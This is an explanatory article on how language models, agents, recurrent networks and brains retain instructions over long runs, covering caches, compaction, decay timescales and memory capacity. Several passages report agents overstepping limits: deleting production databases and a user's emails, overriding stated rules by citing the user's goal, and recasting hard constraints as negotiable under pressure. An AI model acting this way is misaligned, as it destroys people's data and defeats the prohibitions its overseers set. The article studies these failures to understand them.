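# How Long Neural Networks and AI Agents Retain Instructions and Context

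## What it means for a system to retain an instruction

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and reading the results. People often give an agent a goal or a prohibition once, at the start, and then leave it to work for hours. The agent retains that instruction for as long as the instruction affects what it does.

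Suppose a software company asks an agent to tidy the code that handles its customer records. The request begins with a rule never to change the production database, which is the live one that customers depend on. The agent then takes several hundred steps. In each step, the model reads the text so far and writes an action, and the surrounding software runs the action and adds the result to the text. At step 400 a test fails, and the quickest fix is a command that rewrites a table in the production database.

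The rule is an omission constraint, meaning it forbids something. A commission constraint requires something visible, such as ending every reply with a reference number, so a user can see at once when it lapses. An agent can stop retaining a prohibition without any visible sign until it has a reason to do what is forbidden. For 399 steps the agent has had no reason to touch the production database, so the company can infer very little from its good conduct about what it will do at step 400. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025).

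### Where the rule can be kept

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and passes a revised list to the next layer.

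The rule can be stored in the model's weights through a technique called context distillation. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains, a "teacher" copy of the model is given the instruction, a "student" copy is not, and training adjusts the student until its output probabilities match the teacher's. The student then behaves as if the instruction were in its context. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) introduces a variant in which the student trains on responses it has generated itself. The rule stays in the weights however long a session runs. But it takes training to install and then applies wherever anyone uses those weights, so this method suits a general safety policy better than an instruction that one company needs for an afternoon.

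The rule about the database will usually arrive as text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the rule stays available as text within the context window, which is the text the model can read when it produces the next token. The model reads it through a process called attention. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The system stores old keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

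Later tokens cannot change what the cache holds for earlier ones. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) derives this property from the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens. The stored numbers for the instruction "never change the production database" are therefore the same at step 400 as at step 1. Their share of the attention can shrink, however, because the attention weights must add up to one and are spread over far more text by step 400.

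The cache takes up a lot of memory, though. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model has 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. Storing both keys and values at two bytes per number takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. Some systems save memory by permanently evicting cached tokens that look unimportant. Agents more often rely on compaction, in which a model writes a summary of the history and the summary replaces the original. The agent then retains a rule only if the summary repeats it. Rules like *Never change the production database* are most at risk. In real coding sessions, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction kept about 81% of users' constraints, but it dropped instructions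 on how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can recover a specification from the files it has already written, but those files don't record what it was told not to do.

A recurrent network keeps no text at all. It carries everything it has of the past in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, describe the modern form as a compressed key-value cache, with an update that in its simplest gated version reads

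S(t) = α(t) · S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀv(t).

Here S is a matrix. For each new token, the network first shrinks S by multiplying it by the gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from its input, and then adds the product of the token's key k and value v. A 128 by 128 matrix holds 16,384 numbers whether the network has read ten tokens or ten million. No part of the matrix is reserved for the database rule. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) states that fixed-size states do not preserve "individually addressable representations" of past tokens. Many recent models are hybrids, with a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. Park and colleagues name NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, the Qwen3.8 family and Kimi K3 as examples. Hybrids hold the rule in both a cache and a recurrent state.

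### How fast a signal fades

For states that fade, researchers use the notion of a timescale. Take any number that a system produces at every step, such as the activity of one unit in a network, and ask how well its value now predicts its value t steps later. The autocorrelation function gives the answer for each t. It starts at 1, since a signal matches itself perfectly, and usually falls towards 0. In the simplest case it falls exponentially,

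AC(t) = exp(−t/T),

and T is the timescale, the lag at which the correlation has dropped to 1/e, or about 37%. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024), in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, review the ways of estimating it, from reading off the 37% point to fitting the whole curve. With T = 100 steps, 37% of the correlation remains after 100 steps, 14% after 200 and 5% after 300. Every further hundred steps takes away the same 63% of what was left. A recurrent state whose gate stayed at 0.99 would fade at almost exactly this rate, because 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is 0.37.

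Some correlations fade as a power law rather than exponentially. They fall roughly as a fixed power of the elapsed time, steeply at first and then very slowly. The exponential and power-law curves below both pass through 37% at 100 steps.

| Steps elapsed | Exponential, exp(−t/100) | Power law, 1/(1 + t/58) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 5.5% |
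| 10,000 | practically nothing | 0.6% |

Both signals have a timescale of 100 steps by the 37% criterion, but after 1,000 steps one is more than a thousand times stronger than the other. A single timescale can therefore be a poor guide to long runs, which are the ones that matter for agents. Describing real signals often takes a mixture of several exponentials, and a wide enough mixture closely resembles a power law. The dependencies in natural language also follow a power law. Zeraati and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks modelled language better, especially over long distances, when their units had a matching spread of timescales.

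The T that a researcher fits to recorded activity may also differ from the time constant built into a unit, because the unit's connections feed activity back to it. The effective timescale is measured with those connections active, and theory relates it to the network's structure. A timescale is also different from retention. A transformer's internal activity may change almost completely from one token to the next while the database rule stays unchanged in the cache, available at step 400. Slow activity may carry information unrelated to the rule.

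### Loss, neglect and override

Suppose the agent does run the command and rewrites the production table. This is loss if the rule was no longer available to the agent by then. It is neglect if the rule was still in the context but had no effect on the action, perhaps because the agent ran a script from step 300 without recognizing the address in it as the production database's. It is an override if the agent took the rule into account and acted against it, reasoning for instance that the company really wants a working system.

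In everyday talk, "forgetting" an instruction can mean that it is no longer in the context or that it is still there but the system overlooks it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, gives "never modify production" as an example of an instruction that agents forget. Its category of forgetting includes both constraints that scroll out of the context and constraints that recent text overshadows. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the dilution of attention in a long context from deletion by compaction.

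In February 2026, an agent used by the AI researcher Summer Yue appeared to simply lose an instruction. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Simon Willison quotes Yue as saying, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it (Fortune, 2026).

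Override is easiest to see in the text that agents write before acting. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where the agent could not fully reach its goal without breaking a rule. In a sample of 98 runs where agents had orders to complete the task and broke a rule found in an internal document, the agent had first written the rule down in 87. Agents usually justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal. Under the same orders, agents broke rules in 43.6% of runs when the rules came from a document, but in 8.5% when the user had stated the same rules, as the company does in the database example. Override can also happen gradually. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that, after repeated obstacles, reword a hard constraint as a negotiable guideline.

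All three failures can produce the same command and the same damaged table, so the action alone seldom identifies the cause. Forking the conversation can provide more evidence. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) copied each dialogue at a chosen point, gave the model the next task in one copy and asked it to restate the rule in the other. The model could restate the rule in 88.6% of the failures. This is evidence against loss, but loss was already unlikely because the dialogues had only 3 to 12 turns and the model could still read their full text. Kruthof (2026) notes in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* that when the instructions are still in context, a restatement shows that the model can reproduce them on demand but does not test memory. A correct restatement also does not distinguish neglect from override.

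An agent's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what went into it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, then wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The reply, which Gizmodo printed, quoted the agent's safety rules, so the agent could evidently still read them when it answered. But a model composes such an explanation after the event, from the conversation so far and because someone has demanded one.

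Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because an agent can comply with a rule it has lost. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Yue's case with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, using 20 random seeds and five different messages telling it to carry on after compaction. None of the 100 sessions contained an unauthorised deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. The summary had also dropped the rule in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, and an observer who watched only the inbox would have counted all 47 as obedient. When the experimenters re-injected the rule in the first message after compaction, deletions fell to 13 sessions in 100. Loss cannot explain those deletions, because the rule was back in the context.

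To allow for obedience by accident, Wang and colleagues compare compliance after compaction with two other rates: compliance when the model has never seen the rule, and compliance when the rule stands directly before the test question. Their measure, effective retention, is

(after compaction − never seen) / (directly before − never seen).

Suppose a model picks the permitted action 60% of the time with no rule, 90% just after it reads the rule, and 66% after its context is compacted. The rule raised compliance by 30 points at first but by only 6 after compaction, so effective retention is 6/30, or 0.2. The rule has lost four-fifths of its effect even though the model still complies 66% of the time.

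### Turns, tokens, steps and hours

How long an agent retains a rule can be measured in tokens, which count text, in steps, which count actions, or in turns. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a turn as one user request together with everything the agent does before it hands control back, so a single turn may contain several hundred steps. Others, including Wang and colleagues, count every message as a turn. Wang and colleagues' material shows how much these measures can differ over roughly the same length of text.

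| Material, about 100,000 tokens each | Messages | Messages from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | 519 | 257 |
| Agent using tools | 120 | 9 |
| Research agent | 311 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 230 | 1 |

A result such as "the rule held for 12 turns" could therefore describe a few thousand tokens of chat or several days of agent work. Steps don't convert consistently to tokens either. One web-shopping task in *ActKV* (2026) took 25 steps and about 35,000 tokens, or 1,400 tokens a step, while the research agent's messages average a little over 300 tokens. The length of a task also depends on the agent's instructions. When Lee and colleagues told agents to keep going until the work was done, the median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41.

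Hours are the loosest measure. A step that starts a long test may take forty minutes and add one line to the context, whereas the PocketOS deletion took seconds. The time horizon, a common measure of agent ability, is the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. That length is measured by the hours a skilled human would need, not by the agent's own running time.

The right unit for measuring how long a system retains an instruction depends on where the instruction is held. A recurrent state changes with every token, and compaction normally happens when the text reaches a set number of tokens, so both are measured in tokens. Pressure from a user who keeps asking for something the instruction forbids is measured in turns. An hour in which the model processes nothing does not weaken the instruction.

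Whether a larger or differently built model retains an instruction longer depends on what "larger" and "longer" mean. A model with more parameters does not necessarily store more data per token. By Singh's figures, Llama-2-13B stores 0.82 megabytes for each token it reads, while Llama-3-70B, with more than five times the parameters, stores 0.33. For a recurrent network, "longer" means the number of tokens before the trace of the rule becomes too faint to use. A transformer can reread the rule at every step, and the stored copy does not fade, so "longer" means how much work the agent gets through before the rule stops affecting its actions, whether compaction has removed the text or it is still there to read.

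## What theory says about size, architecture and memory

How fast a trace fades in a recurrent network is easiest to work out when the network is linear, meaning that each unit's next value is a weighted sum of all the units' present values. With the activities written as a list x and the connection weights as a matrix W, one step of the network is

x(t+1) = W x(t).

Certain patterns of activity, called modes, keep their shape through this step. The matrix only multiplies such a pattern by a number λ, its eigenvalue, so after t steps a trace stored in that pattern has λᵗ of its original strength. Setting λᵗ equal to exp(−t/T) and taking logarithms gives the decay time:

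T = −1/ln λ.

| Eigenvalue λ | Decay time T, in steps | Trace left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999.5 | 90% |

The formula does not include the number of units, so one unit that keeps 0.999 of its value at each step holds a trace longer than a network of a million units whose largest eigenvalue is 0.99. Connections between units, however, can greatly change the timescale. If two units each keep 0.9 of their own activity and receive 0.09 of the other's, the pair has two modes. The sum of their activities has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and a timescale of 99.5 steps, while the difference has an eigenvalue of 0.81 and a timescale of under five steps. Either unit alone would have a timescale of 9.5 steps. A network's effective timescale can therefore differ from the time constant built into its units.

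Brain models usually use continuous time, for which Zeraati and colleagues give the timescale of a mode as T = −τ/Re(λ), where τ is the unit's time constant and Re(λ) is the real part of the mode's eigenvalue λ. A neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds can take part in a mode that lasts one second if Re(λ) is −0.02.

Long memory of this kind is fragile because the longer it has to last, the more precisely the weights must be set. If a network has a mode with λ = 0.999 and all its weights are 1% too weak, the eigenvalue drops to 0.989 and the decay time falls from 999.5 steps to about 90. If the weights are 1% too strong, the eigenvalue passes 1 and the trace grows instead of fading, by a factor of about 7,700 in a thousand steps.

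Linear networks need this fine tuning, but not all other networks do. A unit that excites itself strongly and then saturates can stay in an "on" state across a wide range of weights. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) describes frozen stabilisation, a principle by which a family of networks organises itself into long-lasting memory states without tuned parameters, even when the networks are small. Nonlinear networks also lack a single fixed set of timescales. Zeraati and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network's eigenvalues describe its behaviour only near one particular state, so a new input can change how fast its activity fades.

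### How gates set the decay

Modern recurrent networks mostly rely on gates. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each unit has a memory cell, and at every step the network multiplies the cell's old content by a forget gate f before adding anything new. If f stays constant and nothing new arrives, the content after t steps is fᵗ of what it was, and the same algebra gives

T = −1/ln f.

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) derive this formula in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, building on earlier work by Tallec and Ollivier. They assume that the input is zero after the starting point and that nothing leaks back into the cell through the network's other connections.

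A gate is much easier to set than a raw weight. The network computes f by passing a number b through a squashing function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), whose output lies between 0 and 1. A timescale of 100 steps needs b = 4.6, and a timescale of 1,000 needs b = 6.9. At b = 6.9, a 1% error in b changes the timescale by about 7%, whereas a 1% error in the linear network's weights cut the timescale elevenfold or made the trace grow without limit.

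The gate also responds to the input. A trained network could in principle hold f near 1 through thousands of lines of test output and lower it when the subject changes, so a gate's average value can be a misleading measure of retention. Mahto and colleagues estimate a unit's timescale from its mean forget gate over a set of test texts. If a gate is 0.999 for 999 steps and 0 for one, its mean is 0.998, which implies a timescale of about 500 steps, but the single zero erases everything the cell held.

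Each unit forgets exponentially, while the dependencies in language fade as a power law. Mahto and colleagues worked out which mix of timescales lets exponential units together match a power law. If the dependence between words falls as t⁻ᵈ with distance t, the units' timescales should follow an inverse gamma distribution with shape parameter d, which has many small values and a long tail of very large ones. They imposed this distribution on one layer with d = 0.56, giving 80% of the units timescales below 20 tokens and the rest timescales ranging into the thousands. By the formula, about 2% of units have timescales above 1,000 tokens, or some 27 in a layer of 1,150. A wider layer has more of these slow units, which is one way size can help even though it does not affect the decay time of any single unit.

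### Limits that grow with the number of units

A network can retain a trace of its input for a long time without retaining it precisely. In an echo state network, the internal connections stay fixed, often at random values, and training adjusts only the readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities. *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2002) teaches the method. In 2001, Jaeger proved that the memory capacity of such a network, a measure of how much past input it can hold, cannot exceed N, the number of units. The test for memory capacity feeds the network a stream of independent random numbers. For each delay k, it trains a readout to reproduce the number that arrived k steps ago and scores the result by its squared correlation with the true number, from 0 for no trace to 1 for perfect recovery. Memory capacity is the sum of these scores over all delays.

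The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and the readout is linear. Without noise, a linear network can come arbitrarily close to N, even if its units form a simple ring, but noise lowers the figure.

A single linear unit shows the trade-off. Its capacity is exactly 1 whatever its eigenvalue λ, so slowing its decay spreads the same capacity over more of the past. With λ = 0.999, the unit has a decay time of about a thousand steps, but its score is only 0.002 for the most recent input and 0.0016 for the input 100 steps back. It holds a blend of roughly the last thousand inputs, and no readout can recover any one of them.

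*Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008) analyzes memory in networks that are themselves noisy. It defines capacity as how clearly a past input still stands out from the noise in the network's state, relative to how clearly it stood out on arrival, summed over all delays. A capacity of 1 is enough to hold one past input at its original clarity, or a hundred inputs at a hundredth of it. Linear networks with "normal" connectivity, a class that includes every network whose connections are equally strong in both directions, have a capacity of exactly 1, however many units they have. The capacity of any linear network with N units is at most N.

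Ganguli's lecture slides illustrate what a network needs to get near N with a chain in which each unit passes its signal to the next and adds some noise. If each link weakens the signal, the total capacity stays constant however long the chain is. If each link passes the signal on at equal strength, noise accumulates and the signal's clarity after k links falls as 1/k, so total capacity grows only as the logarithm of N. If each link amplifies the signal, it stays strong relative to the noise added later, and capacity grows in proportion to N. Ganguli and colleagues show that any linear network reaching the limit must contain a hidden chain of this kind, amplify for a time of order N, and receive its input at the right place.

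Real units saturate, so they cannot amplify a signal forever, and the limit drops to √N. The best design then spreads the growing signal over more units at each stage. If stage k takes k units, a network of N units has room for only about √(2N) stages.

| Noisy network | Capacity with 1,000 units | Capacity with 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal connectivity | 1 | 1 |
| Linear chain, equal strength at each link | 7.5 | 14.4 |
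| Upper limit, saturating units | 32 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit, any linear network | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

N is the number of units, not trained parameters. A fully connected network of N units has N² weights, so a network with a hundred times as many weights has only ten times as many units. This increases capacity at most tenfold, at the linear limit, and about threefold with saturating units.

Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, studied a different way for memory to fail, in which the stored value drifts but the trace does not weaken. Their networks store a continuous quantity, such as an angle, and can rest stably at any value of it, an arrangement called a continuous attractor. Neurons fire at irregular moments, and this noise nudges the stored value a little one way or the other, so after a while the network holds the wrong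 angle.

In the paper's supporting text, Burak and Fiete derive how fast this happens. The variance of the error grows as 2Dt, where t is time and D is proportional to 1/N for a network of N neurons. If the stored angle is typically off by 1 degree after one second, it will be off by 10 degrees after 100 seconds, because the typical error grows with the square root of time. With a hundred times as many neurons, it takes 100 seconds to be off by 1 degree, so storage time at a given precision grows in proportion to N. The derivation assumes a large network, firing that is close to random, and weights tuned so exactly that the stored value doesn't tend to slide in one direction. Better tuning can remove such a slide but not the random error.

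Burak and Fiete also prove a lower bound on D, 2DJ ≥ 1/τ². Here τ is the time constant of a single cell, and J measures how precisely an ideal observer could read the stored value from a brief stretch of firing. If the observer can read the value only poorly, the value must also drift quickly.

The linear growth with N holds for a value that the network stores directly. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* treats a memory network as a noisy communication channel and considers encoding information before storing it, so that some errors can be corrected on recall. Precision still has a limit, which tightens with storage time and the number of items, but how well information survives also depends on how it is arranged across the neurons. The nearest equivalent of neural noise in language models is rounding error, which is usually small, so the noise results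 apply more directly to brains. A limit set by the size of the state applies to both brains and language models.

### What a fixed-size state can recall

Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that no sequence model can have all three of these properties: computation per token that does not grow with the length of the text, a state whose size in bits does not grow with the length, and the ability to recall a number of facts proportional to the length.

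The argument is a matter of counting bits. A text contains n pairs, each made of a key and a value, scattered among filler. The values are independent and drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, so each carries log₂V bits. At the end the model receives one of the keys and must give its value. To answer correctly with probability 1 − ε, the state must hold at least (1 − ε)log₂V − 1 bits about that value, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. The model does not know in advance which key will come up, so the state needs that many bits for every pair, and because the values are independent the bits add up. A state of q bits therefore allows at most

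n = q / ((1 − ε)log₂V − 1)

pairs. One of the small models in Zhou's experiments has a state of 65,536 bits and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, or five bits per value. At 90% accuracy its limit is 65,536/3.5, or 18,724 pairs, whether the text has a hundred thousand tokens or a hundred million.

This calculation does not depend on the amount of computation per token. The theorem includes it because a model with a small state can get around the limit by rereading the original text, which takes longer as the text grows. An agent does something similar when it opens a file that contains its instructions, and retention then depends on whether it opens the file.

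An ordinary transformer has recall but gives up the other two properties, because its cache and its computation per token grow with the text. Zhou sorts 52 published designs in the same way. If a hybrid has even one layer of full attention, its cache still grows, though more slowly than a pure transformer's. If its attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, the hybrid has exact access to those tokens and a compressed state for everything before them. An instruction at the start of a long session is therefore soon held only in the compressed state.

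Some designs let the state grow slowly. Log-linear attention keeps a separate summary for each of several stretches of text. The stretches double in length as they go further back, so a text of a million tokens needs only about 20 summaries, but old text is stored in much less detail than recent text. In a text that long, an instruction in the opening line shares a single summary with roughly the first half million tokens. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve this design by letting the content of the current token determine how much weight each summary gets. This can help a model use the oldest summary when it matters, but it cannot restore detail that the summary lacks.

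The kind of memory a task requires also affects which architecture does better. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares attention with state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, on a problem where the model must estimate a hidden rule from noisy examples. When the task is to combine all the evidence into one running estimate, the simplest models of both kinds can weight an example only by how long ago it came. At best, the state-space model gives examples exponentially less weight as they age, while one layer of linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, weights all the examples in its window equally. The fading weight gives slightly lower total error because it produces useful estimates sooner.

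The result reverses when the model has to pick out one past input by its content. Softmax attention can do this by selecting among the tokens it has kept. A state-space model has to preserve the candidates separately in its state, and Arda and colleagues prove that it needs exponentially greater width to match attention's rate of error. Finding the rule about the production database when a dangerous command comes up looks much more like this task.

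### Why attention dilutes instead of decaying

Softmax turns attention scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The calculation doesn't include elapsed time, so a token from 100,000 tokens ago gets the same weight as the previous token if their scores are equal. Many models use position when computing the scores, which can favour nearby text, but softmax itself has no equivalent of the factor λ that shrinks a recurrent trace at every step.

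The total is where length comes in. As an illustration, take one attention head, which is a single set of queries, keys and values within a layer. Let an instruction occupy m tokens, each scoring g points higher than the n other tokens, which all score the same. Each instruction token then counts eᵍ times as much as any other token, and the instruction's share of the attention is

share = m·eᵍ / (m·eᵍ + n).

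With an instruction of 50 tokens, the formula gives these figures.

| Other tokens, n | Share when g = 3 | Advantage g needed for a share of half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.9 |

Once the instruction's share of attention is small, ten times as much text cuts it to about a tenth. This power-law decline is much slower than exponential decay. A recurrent trace with a timescale of 1,000 tokens would have almost nothing left at 100,000 tokens, where the instruction still gets 1% of the attention head's attention. Keeping a half share requires g = ln(n/m), so each tenfold increase in length raises the required g by only 2.3.

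Training can produce an advantage of that size. The model computes a score by multiplying a query and a key entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the square root of the number of entries. If both have 128 entries of size about 1 and match exactly, the score is 128/√128, or 11.3, while unrelated pairs average around zero. A head with such a match could give the instruction half its attention in a text of about four million tokens. The advantage can also depend on the situation. A head might give the database rule almost no weight while the agent edits documentation, but a great deal when the agent is about to write a database command. An average over the whole session would miss this difference.

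Other mechanisms can also offset dilution. An early layer can copy the relevant information about the rule into the representations of later tokens, so that it is available nearby in subsequent steps. A small share of attention can still have a large effect if the instruction's values are large or later layers amplify them. Repeating the instruction also helps, because it raises m along with n. An agent that restates a 50-token rule every 1,000 tokens keeps the share near 50% at any length, even with g fixed at 3. Only measurements on trained models can show whether attention to opening instructions falls over a long exchange, and controlled conversations have provided some.

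Storage limits likewise constrain what a system can hold but do not determine what training has taught it to keep or use. In Zhou's tests on texts of 64 tokens, three models had fixed states of 65,536 bits and so shared the ceiling of 18,724 pairs. One recalled four pairs and the other two recalled one each. Zhou notes that every fixed-state model used less than 0.1% of its ceiling, but they had little room to do better, because each pair takes up three tokens and at most 20 fit into the text. The comparison between the three models is more informative, because the ceiling does not predict which would do best.

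The ceiling on memory capacity hardly constrains a single instruction. A rule of 50 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 131,000, contains at most 850 bits. One 128 by 128 recurrent matrix, at 16 bits per number, holds 262,144 bits, enough to store the rule about 300 times. A recurrent network that loses the rule after a million tokens therefore had room to keep it, but training did not make the network protect it, so its gates let the rule fade or later text overwrote it. A transformer can fail to follow the rule even when it is still in the cache, if no attention head gives it any weight.

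## Recordings from brains

Brains are networks of recurrently connected neurons, and people can follow an instruction for hours. Brain recordings can therefore test whether larger recurrent networks retain information about their past activity for longer. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's intrinsic timescale is how long its spiking rate stays correlated with its own past rate when no stimulus is driving it.

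### From spike counts to a timescale

The standard way of estimating an intrinsic timescale comes from Murray and colleagues (2014), who pooled recordings that six research groups had made from 26 monkeys. They used the moments before each trial of a task, when the monkey was holding its gaze on a point or its hand on a lever and waiting. They cut this period, which lasted at least half a second, into bins of 50 milliseconds and counted each neuron's spikes in every bin. Then they compared the bins across trials. If the trials with unusually many spikes in the first bin also tend to have unusually many in the third, some of the neuron's activity has persisted for 100 milliseconds. Every pair of bins gives a correlation for its time lag, and Murray and colleagues fitted these correlations with

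R(t) = A · [exp(−t/T) + B].

T is the intrinsic timescale, and A sets the height of the curve. The offset B represents fluctuations so slow that they barely decay within the waiting period. The fit covers all the recorded neurons in an area together, so each area has one T per dataset. The timescales increased from sensory to prefrontal areas.

| Area of monkey cortex | Intrinsic timescale |
|---|---|
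| Primary touch area | 65 ms |
| Visual motion area | 64–77 ms |
| Parietal area | 91–138 ms |
| Secondary touch area | 149 ms |
| Lateral prefrontal | 127–195 ms |
| Orbitofrontal | 176–188 ms |
| Anterior cingulate | 257–340 ms |

The ranges reflect differences between datasets. In one dataset, the monkeys played a competitive game, and neurons in three of the areas also carried a trace of past rewards. That trace faded about ten times more slowly than the intrinsic timescale, but the areas ranked in the same order on both measures.

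These timescales depend heavily on the method. Zeraati and colleagues note that spikes give timescales of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, electrical fields give values about ten times shorter, and brain scans based on blood oxygen give values of seconds. Short trials also bias the estimates downwards. The choice of fit can even determine whether the hierarchy appears. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* found it in mice only when the fit included lags of more than a second.

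Zeraati and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "timescale" in this research. A biophysical time constant belongs to a component, such as a neuron's membrane. Models typically use 5 to 50 milliseconds for the membrane. An activity timescale is the effective timescale of the connected network. A response timescale comes from the input or the task; for instance, neurons' activity may fluctuate slowly because the film an animal is watching changes slowly. Any measured value is likely to mix the three.

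Intrinsic and response timescales both lengthen from sensory to prefrontal cortex, but Zeraati and colleagues report that the two are not correlated within single neurons. A neuron whose activity changes slowly at rest therefore does not necessarily retain a stimulus for long. Researchers who apply the autocorrelation method to language models have a similar problem, because the text itself has slow and fast patterns.

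Timescales can also change from moment to moment while the network's size stays the same. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* reports that activity in the visual cortex of monkeys has a fast timescale of about 5 milliseconds and a slow one of about 100, and that attention lengthens only the slow one. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* found that human prefrontal timescales lengthen while a person holds information in working memory, and that they predict how well that person performs.

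### The slowest neurons in the mouse brain

Most of this work covers the cortex, but Shi, Zeraati and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, analysed 27,960 neurons from 223 regions across the mouse brain. They used ten minutes of activity recorded while the animals had no task, and fitted each neuron with a mixture of up to four exponentials. The fit was good for 11,468 neurons (41%), about half of which needed two timescales. The other recordings were too noisy or too rhythmic for exponential curves.

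Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were typically about five times slower than those in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. This suggests that slow activity is not mainly a mark of advanced thought. Median timescales ranged from tens of milliseconds in some cortical regions to several seconds in many midbrain and hindbrain regions. Shi and colleagues suggest that the slow regions integrate information about the state of the body, since the hindbrain helps regulate breathing, circulation and food intake. The long timescales there are not evidence that the hindbrain stores instructions.

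In the cortex, timescales tended to rise with an area's place in the anatomical hierarchy, with a moderate correlation of 0.41, but in the thalamus the correlation was not significant. Neurons that responded to the animal's choice or reward during a task had longer timescales than other neurons, but neurons that responded to the visual stimulus did not.

Timescales also varied widely within each region. An earlier conference abstract, *Universal scaling of intrinsic timescales across the whole mouse brain* (Shi, Zeraati and colleagues, 2025), describes this spread as a power law with an exponent near 2, so neurons with timescales longer than two seconds are about half as common as those with timescales longer than one second. In the full paper, the power law holds only above a cutoff, which lies near or above the median in most of the brain, and another skewed distribution, the log-normal,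 fits about as well.

If many neurons with this spread contribute equally to a signal, its correlation fades roughly in proportion to 1/t, by the same principle Mahto and colleagues used in their language model. But Shi and colleagues fitted correlations only up to a lag of five seconds, so their data cannot show whether the pattern continues for minutes or hours.

### Larger assemblies, more connections and larger brains

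There is a plausible way for size to slow activity down. Stern, Istrate and Mazzucato (2023), in *A reservoir of timescales emerges in recurrent circuits with heterogeneous neural assemblies*, model the cortex as a set of assemblies, which are groups of neurons that respond alike and excite one another. Each unit in the model represents one assembly, and its activity x follows

dx/dt = −x + s · tanh(x) + input from the other assemblies.

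The first term makes the activity decay, and the second feeds it back into the same assembly. The self-coupling s represents the assembly's size. When s is well above 1, the feedback can hold the assembly in either a high or a low state until fluctuating input from the rest of the network switches it to the other. The average time between switches grows roughly exponentially with s, so assemblies of different sizes can have timescales that differ by orders of magnitude.

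With a suitable spread of s, the model reproduces the timescales of neurons in monkey orbitofrontal cortex, which range from about 10 milliseconds to a few seconds. Assemblies of different sizes could therefore explain the recordings, but the match doesn't show that they do, because Stern and colleagues fitted the model to the timescales and had no measured assembly sizes. They also note that s can represent the strength of the connections within an assembly. In that case, a small, strongly connected assembly could be as slow as a large, weakly connected one.

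Zenari, Taffarello and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits*, tested the size explanation on MICrONS, a dataset that combines a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with recordings of its neurons' activity. They used an algorithm to sort the neurons into clusters by their wiring, then compared cluster size with timescale in 490 recorded neurons. The correlation was weak and changed sign depending on how many clusters the algorithm looked for. It was statistically significant in 3 of 90 fits, about what chance would produce. This is the most direct test so far, and it doesn't support the size explanation, though clusters found from wiring may not match the assemblies in the model.

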